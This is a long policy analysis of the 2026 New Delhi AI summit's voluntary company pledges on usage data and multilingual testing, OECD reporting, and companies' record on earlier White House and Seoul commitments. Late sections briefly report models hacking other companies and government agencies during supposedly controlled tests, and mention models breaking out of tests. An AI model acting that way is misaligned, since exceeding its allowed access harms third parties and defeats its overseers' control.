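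In March 2026, the OECD called for volunteers to test a new version, and organisations from seven countries took part. It launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May. According to the OECD (2026), the new form is simpler, has different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI, and covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Version 2.0 also has a checkbox for multilingual testing. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* describes this as evaluation "for under-represented languages and cultural contexts", including work with "local ecosystems", and asks the company to specify what it does. The evaluation pledge uses nearly the same words, as the ministry's statement in Global Government Forum shows. The OECD probably added the checkbox with the New Delhi commitments in mind, since it says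 version 2.0 takes account of other voluntary commitments. It is less clear whether the new form covers the usage pledge, because the OECD's announcements do not mention usage statistics among the changes.

OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD then publishes the report in full on its OECD.AI website, under the organisation's name. The *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that staff "will not assess or verify the substance", and the organisation has to attest that its answers are accurate. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for filing too rarely, giving false information or acting contrary to its report. Because the OECD doesn't check the answers, removal on either of the last two grounds depends on a journalist, a rival or an employee noticing the problem.

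Organisations can file at any time, but only reports received by 1 September 2026 count towards the OECD's next review. The first review came out in September 2025, about five months after the first deadline. At the same pace, the next would appear around February 2027, in time for the Geneva summit, but would not cover what signatories did in the last months before it. The OECD may also be slow to publish individual reports. Its website gives 31 of them the same publication date, 2 October 2026, although it assigns 16 of those to the second quarter of the year. If so, a report filed in May 2027 may not be online before the summit.

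### Which signatories have filed

In late November 2026, the OECD website listed reports from about half of the known signatories. The page counts in the table come from an appendix to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings study of the first round of Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports.

| Signatory | First report | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | October 2025, 23 pages | None |
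| Anthropic | April 2025, 10 pages | Yes |
| Google | April 2025, 28 pages | Probably |
| Microsoft | April 2025, 60 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI | April 2025, 30 pages | Yes |
| Cohere | October 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | None | None |
| BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI, Soket AI | None | None |

Amazon's report was more than a year old by then. The pilot's rules required a new one every 12 months, although the OECD now only "invites" organisations to update theirs annually. Amazon and Mistral were among the more than 50 organisations that had promised in May to file under version 2.0, but neither had done so. Anthropic was not among them but had filed.

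The missing reports do not breach the New Delhi commitments, because companies can choose another channel. The four Indian developers also have some excuse that does not apply to Meta. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours, but Brookings found that small companies often lack the staff and policy knowledge to deal with it.

### What Brookings found

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published its study in January 2026 with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others who had designed or used the framework. They found that filling in the form helped companies find gaps in their policies, decide who was responsible for what and get departments to use the same terms. They also found that business customers could learn, before signing a contract, how a supplier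 deals with security flaws or tests its models.

The reports were much less useful for comparing companies. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten also gave details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. If the linked pages are rewritten, readers will struggle to tell what changed between two reports.

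Most answers were also general and hard to verify. Companies described tests without giving error rates or scores, and often did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave fairly little detail and pointed to their own policy documents. Part of the problem was that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer with a yes and a paragraph of description. Version 2.0's box on multilingual testing has the same weakness. A company could tick it after testing one model on 50 Hindi questions or every model in 40 languages.

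Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports include more numbers, meet a minimum level of detail and state which parts an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what findings. Companies may resist some of this, as participating organisations objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring or ranking the reports. Brookings suggests that governments could encourage companies to accept closer comparison by considering good reports when they buy AI systems. India's government could do this without a new law, and it would give most signatories a stronger incentive than a logo on the OECD's website.

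Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. The study criticizes large developers, so these ties probably did not soften its findings much. The survey is weaker evidence than the study's reading of the reports, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels.

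### Whether the pledges produce measurable outcomes

India's ambassador to the United States, Vinay Mohan Kwatra, spoke at the launch of the Brookings study four weeks before the summit. He said the summit would move the discussion from commitments to outcomes, and towards "benchmarked and measurable global progress", according to the transcript in Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He was talking about the summit as a whole, but the two company pledges are among its most concrete products, so it is fair to look for such progress in them.

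The pledges set no baselines or targets, but it will be easy to count how many signatories have published findings under the usage pledge by June 2027. The ministry wants those findings to help governments "craft informed strategies", and only governments can show that this has happened. A state labour department might, for example, report that it moved money to smaller towns after seeing how few people there use ChatGPT.

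The outcome of the evaluation pledge is easier to measure, because tests can show whether a model's answers in Assamese, for example, have improved. But it is hard to attribute any improvement to the pledge. New models tend to be better than old ones in many languages anyway, because developers use more data and computing power. To show that its testing had helped, a company would need to describe a fault the tests exposed, what it changed as a result, and the scores before and after. So the ambassador's claim could still come true for this pledge, but only if companies record more than the pledge requires.

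### A test for each pledge

The table lists proposed criteria for judging whether a signatory has met its commitments. The criteria are unofficial, and only the entries marked "in the pledge" come from the commitments themselves.

| Point | Usage pledge | Evaluation pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Public findings on real use, anonymised and aggregated (in the pledge) | A public report on tests in under-represented languages, covering a model the company currently offers |
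| Date | By the Geneva summit, 21 June 2027 (in the pledge) | The same date |
| Method | How the company chose and sorted conversations, and which products it left out | Who wrote the questions, who marked the answers and how often native speakers agreed with any AI judge |
| Sample | Number of conversations or users, with at least some data from after 19 February 2026 | About 400 questions per language |
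| Languages | Share of use by language, and the smallest group the company will publish | A list of languages, with at least one low-resource language |
| Results | Main uses in each large market, including India | A separate score for each language |
| Change | The same measure in early 2026 and in 2027 | Scores for an early-2026 model and a current one on the same questions |
| Verification | Outside researchers who can check the sorting or choose their own questions | An outside group that keeps some questions private and runs them itself |

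A signatory that satisfies the first two rows has kept the usage pledge as written. The other rows show whether its findings are useful to a government. The evaluation pledge as written is even easier to keep, since helping to build a dataset is probably enough, though doing so is no evidence that a company's products have improved.

The figure of 400 questions is based on the size of the change a test needs to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's February 2026 model answers 248 of 400 Marathi questions correctly (62 per cent) and its 2027 model answers 288 (72 per cent). The usual 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two such scores is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 400), or about 6.5 percentage points, so the 10-point gain is probably real. With 100 questions the margin would be 13 points, and the same gain could be luck. A calculation that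 accounted for both models answering the same questions would usually give a slightly smaller margin, but 400 is a sensible minimum for a company with Google's or Microsoft's resources.

The missing baseline is also less of a problem for testing than for the usage pledge. A company that has kept its old model can run it on new questions today. But nobody can now ask users what they were doing in February 2026, and companies may have deleted their old usage records to protect privacy. The baseline for the usage pledge therefore has to come from figures that companies had already published or stored.

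Some rows need adjusting for smaller signatories. Gnani.ai makes speech systems, so it could report word error rates for recorded calls instead of scores on written questions. Soket AI may have too few users in some languages to publish anything about them safely, in which case explaining the gap should be enough.

### Applying the test to Anthropic

Anthropic is a good company to try the criteria on because it has published a lot about usage and has announced a specific testing project in India. It had already kept the usage pledge as written by the end of 2026. Its Economic Index reports are public, contain only grouped figures, include data from after the announcement, and came out well before the deadline. The company also explains its method, sample sizes and many of the exclusions.

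It covers languages and change over time less well. Its findings on India are mainly about states and tasks, so an education ministry cannot learn from them what Tamil speakers use Claude for. Its index of use per person gives a baseline for India, but Anthropic has changed its sampling since February, so a different figure in 2027 might reflect the new method as well as a real change in use. Anthropic could solve this by calculating the index for one period with both methods and publishing the results side by side.

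On verification, Anthropic gets partial credit for its trial with outside researchers, who studied new topics and did not check the Economic Index itself.

Anthropic has not yet met the evaluation pledge. Its farming and law tests with Indian partners were still under way at the last report, and announcing them does not satisfy any of the proposed criteria. The company's work on Indian training data does not satisfy them either, because better data does not by itself show that users get better answers. Anthropic would meet nearly all the criteria if the partners published the questions before June 2027, with scores by language for an old and a current version of Claude. It would be weakest on verification, because Adalat AI has ties to the company.

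Anthropic's filings under the Hiroshima framework hardly affect this verdict. Its first report was 10 pages, the shortest of the five from American signatories, but the company has published far more useful figures elsewhere. Judging the pledges by OECD filings alone would probably put the companies in the wrong order.

The main releases of usage data since February came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The June 2027 deadline is a more serious test for the other eight known signatories.

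### Who could check

Partnership on AI has come closest to volunteering to monitor progress. After the summit, it promised to track commitments from the whole summit series, including New Delhi, and to show "exactly where we stand on implementation". It planned to discuss progress at two UN-linked meetings in 2026, before the Geneva summit.

It has already done similar work, which Smith (2026) summarises in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. The reviewers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 AI developers, including all seven known foreign signatories, share usage information, support research on social effects, report incidents and publish user feedback. They found that several leading companies were working out what to share and how, while the rest were slow. The public knew more than ever about usage and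 possible effects on jobs, but still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were.

A review of this kind can establish whether a company has published its method, sample and results, but not whether they are correct, because the reviewers see the same documents as everyone else. None of the four Indian signatories was among the 13 companies. Partnership on AI has AI companies among its partners, which gives critics a reason to want a second opinion.

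Checking scores in Indian languages requires people who speak them. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, a government-backed network of Indian research institutions, would be a natural choice for this work, and version 2.0 of the OECD form lists "national AI institutes" among the local partners companies might work with. But no published account of the pledges gives the institute a role. If it took one on, it could keep a few hundred questions in each language private and run them on every signatory's models in the same week. That would also solve the problem of companies choosing tests that suit them. To do this credibly, the institute would need some independence from MeitY, since the ministry supports four of the signatories.

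### Follow-up before Geneva

MeitY does not appear to have announced how it will follow up on the pledges. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that the ministry would release a separate AI consultation paper within a month, but it had not done so by early December. The ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay does not bear directly on the pledges, but a ministry struggling to keep up with new models may have little time to follow up with companies.

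The Swiss hosts have said more about their plans but not about the pledges. On 12 August the government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, the physicist who led CERN until 2025, in charge of preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) looks forward to partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit". Neither that document nor the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' description of the event mentions the New Delhi commitments. New hosts usually want results of their own, so there is some risk that the deadline will pass without anyone at the summit publicly asking about it.

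There is reason to expect at least some Swiss interest in the two pledges, since both fit well with the aims Swiss leaders have described. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, said in July that Switzerland would emphasise the participation of developing countries in 2027 and wanted AI governance to work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In October the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called India a key partner for the summit and supported fair access to the benefits of AI, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

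The agenda is also still open to suggestions. ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich held a round table on 1 April and collected 55 written submissions, then sent the Swiss government a report on 13 April, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. Switzerland is now planning a series of public consultations and events called Road to Geneva, which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can join. India could use one to ask the signatories for figures in a common format. If it did so early in 2027, companies would still have time to run an old model and a new one on the same questions before June.

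## How well companies kept earlier voluntary pledges

All seven known foreign signatories of the New Delhi commitments had made similar promises before, first to the White House and then at the Seoul summit. Neither set of promises was legally binding, but outsiders have since checked how well companies kept them. Their findings are the best available guide to how reliable unenforced pledges are. The four Indian developers took part in neither, so they have no comparable record.

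### The White House commitments

President Biden's administration secured eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models by attacking them as a hostile user would, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
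- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish their models' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses
- research the risks of AI to society
- use AI to address major social problems, and help people understand it

The companies meant to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, one of which was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. The White House had not explained what "empowers" meant, so the researchers gave the point to any company that named such a team and showed that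 the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 per cent. Assuming each awarded points at about the same rate as in the final scores, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

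The average score was 53.3 per cent, or 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 per cent, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that later made the New Delhi commitments averaged 70 per cent, more than the rest. Cohere scored lowest of the seven, at about 43 per cent.

Companies scored highest on identifying AI-generated content, averaging 92.2 per cent. Half of them did not make audio or image models and so met most of these indicators automatically, but the other half still averaged 83.9 per cent, higher than the average for any other commitment. Every company also reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since describing a model's capabilities also advertises it.

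Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of them got zero. The study gives the average as 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Companies averaged 34.4 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

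### What the scores leave out

A company that kept a promise without publishing any evidence scored zero for it. Only the commitment on public reporting required publication, so the average measures demonstrated compliance, and actual compliance may have been higher. This matters most for model weights, because describing a company's defences in detail could help a thief. The researchers accepted this, but noted that at least one company had disclosed something about each security measure.

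Some scores may also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step, even when the company's other actions contradicted it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6 per cent, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what the White House wanted. The usage data published since February has the same limitation.

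Companies' own progress reports were not always reliable. Meta said that publishing documents about its models met the commitment on sharing information, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public documents. Salesforce took credit for a reward programme that did not specify whether it covered AI systems. Wang and colleagues preferred Anthropic's approach of listing each commitment on a web page next to what the company has done, but they did not treat the page as proof of compliance.

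They recommended that future commitments define success, suit each company's role in the industry, and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report after six months. The usage pledge partly follows the last recommendation because its purpose is publication, but neither New Delhi pledge defines success or is tailored to each company's role.

### The Seoul frameworks

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit the following February. Under the text, which AGORA reproduces, each framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable, explain how the company would stay below that level, and set out what it would do if a model crossed it. In the extreme case, companies promised not to develop or deploy the model. They could change their approach as the science developed, as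 long as they explained the changes publicly.

According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), three signatories already had safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other 13 signatories had about nine months to write one.

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, graded all 16 companies after the 10 February 2025 deadline. Six had fully met the commitment, four had partly met it and six had fallen short, according to a summary in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

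These grades depend partly on what one organisation considers an adequate framework. *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, a forum post by the tracker's creator, criticised two newly published frameworks for disclaimers that seemed to let the companies abandon their promises if competitors behaved worse or if keeping them was bad for business. A strict grader could reasonably fail such a framework, while a lenient one would credit the company with publishing it by the deadline.

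xAI had only a draft in February. It gave itself until 10 May to finish and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The version now in use is dated August 2025.

Companies also neglected the smaller promise in the Seoul text to report each model's capabilities and limits. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information, apparently breaking promises it had made at the White House and in Seoul. In July, Fortune (2025) found that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report.

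### Where the Seoul promises stand in 2026

Twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments by late 2025, and twelve of them had published frameworks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax had published nothing that counted as a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight, including all three Chinese signatories.

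Progress largely stopped after the deadline. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) had already counted twelve published frameworks in May 2025. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers. In October, Mistral launched a preview of its largest model and said it was red-teaming the model with security specialists and state authorities before releasing the weights. Red-teaming is one of the practices in the Seoul text, but outsiders cannot tell from it what level of risk Mistral would refuse to accept.

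All seven foreign companies on the New Delhi list have published a Seoul framework. None of the eight companies that failed to publish one is on the list. The known New Delhi signatories therefore have a better record as a group than the Seoul signatories did, and most of them will probably publish something before the Geneva summit.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve Seoul frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low. The researchers said this may be natural in such a young field, but that the commitments were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

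Several companies have also weakened their frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and all four have since diluted or dropped that promise. Anthropic did so in February 2026, the month it made the New Delhi commitments, by replacing binding promises with industry-wide recommendations that it does not commit to following alone. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions of Anthropic's policy.

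The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach, so a weaker framework is not necessarily a breach. But if a company removed the part of its framework most likely to restrain it, METR's list would not change, because the company would still have a framework on its website.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies for releasing their models' weights, even though customers can add their own safety controls. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the grades. It is easier to verify that companies have weakened their promises, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

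It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic told the institute that it had substantially implemented its own framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, which would be better evidence than a company's survey answer.

### What seems to raise compliance

Two sets of pledges are too few to prove what makes companies keep them, and the companies that complied best often had the most staff and public attention. The two sets still differ in some useful ways.

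| Feature | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific deliverable | Only for public reporting | A safety framework | Usage findings, but no report on testing |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | June 2027, for the usage pledge only |
| Government counterpart | United States | Britain and South Korea | India |
| Outside scoring | One detailed study | A tracker, a public list and an index | None yet |
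| Related law | State laws cover some of the same issues | EU and state laws cover similar ground | No equivalent in India |

A promise is much easier to check when it calls for a specific deliverable. Wang and colleagues needed 30 indicators and a long search to assess the White House commitments, and at first disagreed on a quarter of their decisions. METR could produce a useful list for the Seoul commitments by checking whether each company had published a framework. A similar list would work for the usage pledge but not for the evaluation pledge, which does not require a report.

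Deadlines seem to help too, especially when they coincide with a summit. Of the 13 companies without a framework in September 2024, seven had probably produced at least a draft by the following February. The other six still had no suitable one at the end of 2025. xAI had a draft ready for the Paris summit but missed the deadline it later set for itself. This is only one company, but a deadline plausibly works better when ministers and journalists are watching. A New Delhi signatory that has published nothing by the end of the Geneva summit may never do so.

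The missing model reports suggest that companies are worse at duties they must repeat with every release. The usage pledge should be easier to keep because it is apparently a one-off. Companies should ideally repeat language testing for every new model, including those they rush out to catch up with a competitor. Without a deadline or a required report, this is the kind of work they are most likely to delay or skip.

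A working relationship with a particular agency seems to matter more than making the pledge to a government. All 16 companies made their promises to the White House, but the only two that demonstrably shared information with the government had agreements with its AI institute. India's IT ministry could try something similar by asking each signatory to agree with the IndiaAI Safety Institute on a few languages and a testing date.

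The evidence that outside scoring influences companies is mixed. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that there was hardly any interest in its survey at first, but that five of nine companies completed the latest one. He has an obvious interest in saying that his index works. The Midas Project publicly criticised Mistral in February 2025, but the company still had no framework sixteen months later. The leading companies also weakened their promises while several organisations were grading them. Scores are useful to governments and customers, but they do not seem to put much pressure on companies by themselves.

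The threat of law looks more effective. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. In the same period, some of these companies were weakening their promises to pause, so the laws may have produced more detailed documents without making companies more cautious. No such law backs the New Delhi commitments.

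### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that they let companies try out methods that lawmakers can later make compulsory. Some evidence for this comes from Europe. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks from them, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper by Oxford researchers, compared the Code's safety measures with documents that companies had already published and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. Regulators could therefore ask for things that several developers had already said they did.

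EU legislators were already negotiating the Act when the White House announced its first commitments, so the pledges did not produce it, but they probably had more influence on its details. Stelling and colleagues describe a similar process in newer laws, which increasingly make companies' safety frameworks part of their reporting duties, so officials can demand documents that companies first wrote voluntarily.

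American state laws also require incident reporting that voluntary pledges had failed to secure. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic has written reporting procedures to match California's law and the EU's. OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that it would share information about risks, but it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, according to the Future of Life Institute.

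A law also covers companies that don't want to take part. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the EU AI Act still applies to both. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can comply with the Act by other means. The rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. By contrast, a company that doesn't join the New Delhi commitments has no duty to publish anything about its users.

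Others argue that pledges instead delay law by making a problem look solved. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation replaced them. Three years later, Axios wrote that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

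Some companies have also become less supportive of regulation since making their pledges. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for federal licensing and outside audits. Two years later, he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This is consistent with companies offering pledges in place of law, but does not prove that they do. Altman could have changed his mind for commercial or political reasons, and OpenAI might have opposed licensing just as strongly without having made any pledges.

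The pledges did not stop governments from acting. California and New York passed their laws while the commitments were in force. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model within days of its release. After three years of voluntary commitments, there was still no federal law designed for this purpose, so the department had to use export controls, which exist to restrict sales abroad.

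On this evidence, pledges help most where lawmakers already intend to legislate and need workable details. Where lawmakers don't plan to legislate, a pledge can end up as the only rule, and companies can weaken it when it becomes inconvenient. At the Seoul summit, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promises but said that formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

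India, which has no separate AI law, is closer to the second situation. If it makes some voluntary measures mandatory, as its guidelines committee expected, the usage pledge could be a good model. Officials could require every large developer to provide the most useful tables that companies have already published, such as use by state or by type of task. A rule on language testing would be harder to write because companies have not promised to publish the methods or scores that officials would need.

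## The dispute over what the pledges leave out

Neither New Delhi pledge covers loss of human control over AI, threats to national security or the safety of children. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, told Fortune that people at the summit had discussed all three in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none had reached the official outcome.

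Usage data will not make up for what the pledges leave out. If thirty people used a chatbot to plan attacks on power stations, a company that publishes data only on groups of at least 100 users would leave them out. The rule that protects patients' privacy also hides attackers. Companies do look for such people, but privately. OpenAI's main series has no data on children because it excludes everyone under 18. The published categories mostly describe what users want from a model, so they would not record a model breaking out of a test on its own.

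The evaluation pledge comes closer to addressing safety. Safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English, and a company could fulfill the pledge by checking whether its model refuses dangerous requests in Telugu, or how it answers a distressed teenager in Tamil. But it could also fulfill the pledge by testing only crop advice.

Critics outside the catastrophic-risk camp pointed to other omissions. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council's digital research group (DFRLab), Konstantinos Komaitis wrote that the governments' Declaration had no concrete mechanisms against biased systems, misuse of surveillance or job losses. He also thought the summit had avoided the subjects of deepfakes, information warfare and the environmental cost of large models.

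Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, was more hopeful. He told Fortune that it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements in which governments protect their people. His position is still close to Brakel's, because he welcomed the existence of the pledges rather than their content, and the agreements he wants would have to cover much of what Brakel found missing.

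Fortune printed no reply to Brakel from the companies or Indian officials. The nearest thing to an official answer is the ministry's guidelines of November 2025, which predate the criticism. They list loss of control and national security among the risks of AI, so the omission was not due to ignorance.

### The case for a narrower subject

There is a good case for India's choice, because jobs, language and access are also questions of governance, and getting them wrong can hurt people. For example, if a nurse at a rural clinic consults a chatbot that misreads a question in Santali and gives the wrong dose, a patient could die. That would be a failure of safety as well as inclusion, and testing the chatbot for bioweapons knowledge in English would not have revealed the risk.

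Countries that build no frontier models need this kind of information most. California can demand an incident report from a developer within days, and the American government has had agreements to test models. Nepal has neither power, but it still has to decide which chatbots to allow in its schools and which workers to retrain. It cannot find out what its citizens use ChatGPT for without the companies' help. DFRLab called the summit's emphasis on health, farming, education and livelihoods a useful corrective to a debate that often concentrates on existential risk or competition between companies.

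A modest text can also attract support that a demanding one would lose. In September 2026, over 20 governments, including Germany's and Canada's, signed a declaration in favour of compulsory tests and outside reviews for the most powerful models, according to the AFP story *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (New Vision, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign it, but all five are among the 90 countries that support the New Delhi Declaration. India, as host, wanted Washington and Beijing to support the same text, and leaving out the hardest subjects was probably part of what that required.

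This last argument is much stronger for the Declaration than for the company pledges. The Seoul commitments dealt with severe risk and were more demanding, yet more companies signed them than are known to have signed the New Delhi pledges. The comparison is rough because politics had changed a lot in between, but it doesn't suggest that companies would have refused to sign a pledge that mentioned safety.

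Countries without frontier models could also be harmed by them. New Vision reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all admitted that their models hacked other companies, and even government agencies, during supposedly controlled tests. A government with no AI developers of its own has few chances to question the people who run these companies, many of whom were in one building in New Delhi in February. India had good reasons to put language and jobs on the agenda, but those reasons do not explain why there was no room for a third pledge.

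### Did the pledges displace the Seoul commitments?

The New Delhi and Seoul commitments are compatible as promises. All seven foreign companies on the New Delhi list had already accepted the Seoul commitments, and nothing in the published accounts releases them. The two sets barely overlap in subject, and a company can both publish usage figures and maintain a safety framework. Testing a model's answers in Marathi does not have to take staff away from testing whether it helps with cyberattacks.

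Several companies had still not delivered the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. The New Delhi summit was an obvious place to ask them why, but the published accounts of the pledges include no such follow-up, and the governments did not mention safety in their main statement.

Safety had probably already lost its place on the summit's agenda, rather than being displaced by the pledges. Some policymakers told Fortune that the move from governance to commerce had begun in Paris a year earlier, and the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. The pledges took up only a few minutes of the programme. Without them, the summit would probably have had no company commitments of this kind and no more discussion of catastrophic risk on the main stage than it did.

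DFRLab partly defends the New Delhi summit on the grounds that earlier summits did not produce binding standards either, and aimed for practical results such as a new safety institute or, in Paris, philanthropic funding. By that standard, New Delhi did reasonably well. But the practical results at Bletchley and Seoul were about safety, and somebody has to maintain them. If each host launches its own pledges and none checks the previous ones, pledges will accumulate faster than they are kept.

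Companies might also use an easy pledge to distract from a hard one. Anthropic weakened its safety framework in the same month it joined the New Delhi commitments. There is no evidence that the two decisions were connected, and Anthropic had commercial and competitive reasons for weakening the framework that were unrelated to India.

### Who decides

Other critics are concerned more with who has power over AI than with which risks the pledges cover. The people Vaishnaw called to the stage who can be identified were all company executives or heads of Indian development projects. DFRLab criticised the summit for focusing on governments and corporations and lacking robust representation for civil society and workers' organisations.

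That judgement was about the whole summit, but it applies especially well to the usage pledge. The companies promise evidence about jobs, yet no public account of the pledge mentions workers having any say in what the companies measure. A union of call centre staff would want to know how many jobs a client cut after buying an automated system, while a company that sells such systems is more likely to publish the number of hours saved.

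The pledges also leave the distribution of resources unchanged. The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune. The companies keep the conversations under the usage pledge, and under the evaluation pledge they can use datasets that local groups help build to improve products they sell. A teacher in Guwahati who writes test questions may get a chatbot with better Assamese, but no influence over its price, its rules or whether it remains available.

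Availability is a real concern, as Washington's order to suspend one of Anthropic's models in June showed. Yoshua Bengio told Fortune in February that relying on a foreign partner is fine if it seems trustworthy, and that everyone else should prepare a "Plan B". European governments had also begun to worry about such reliance after President Trump's attempts to acquire Greenland.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the American reply in his summit speech, arguing that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country because AI depends on so many technologies, and that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available. He is right that very few countries could make their own chips, data centres and frontier models. But the argument also suits the United States as an exporter of AI, and a country that builds its public services on American models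 still runs the risk that the US government will cut off its access.

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, thought the photographs gave a misleading picture. Away from the cameras, he saw "real hunger" for AI that is open-source, sovereign and suited to local cultures. Open models shift some control from developers to users, because a hospital that runs one on its own computers can keep using it whatever the developer decides. The demand Surman saw is a reason for optimism about the summit, though the pledges do nothing to encourage open models.

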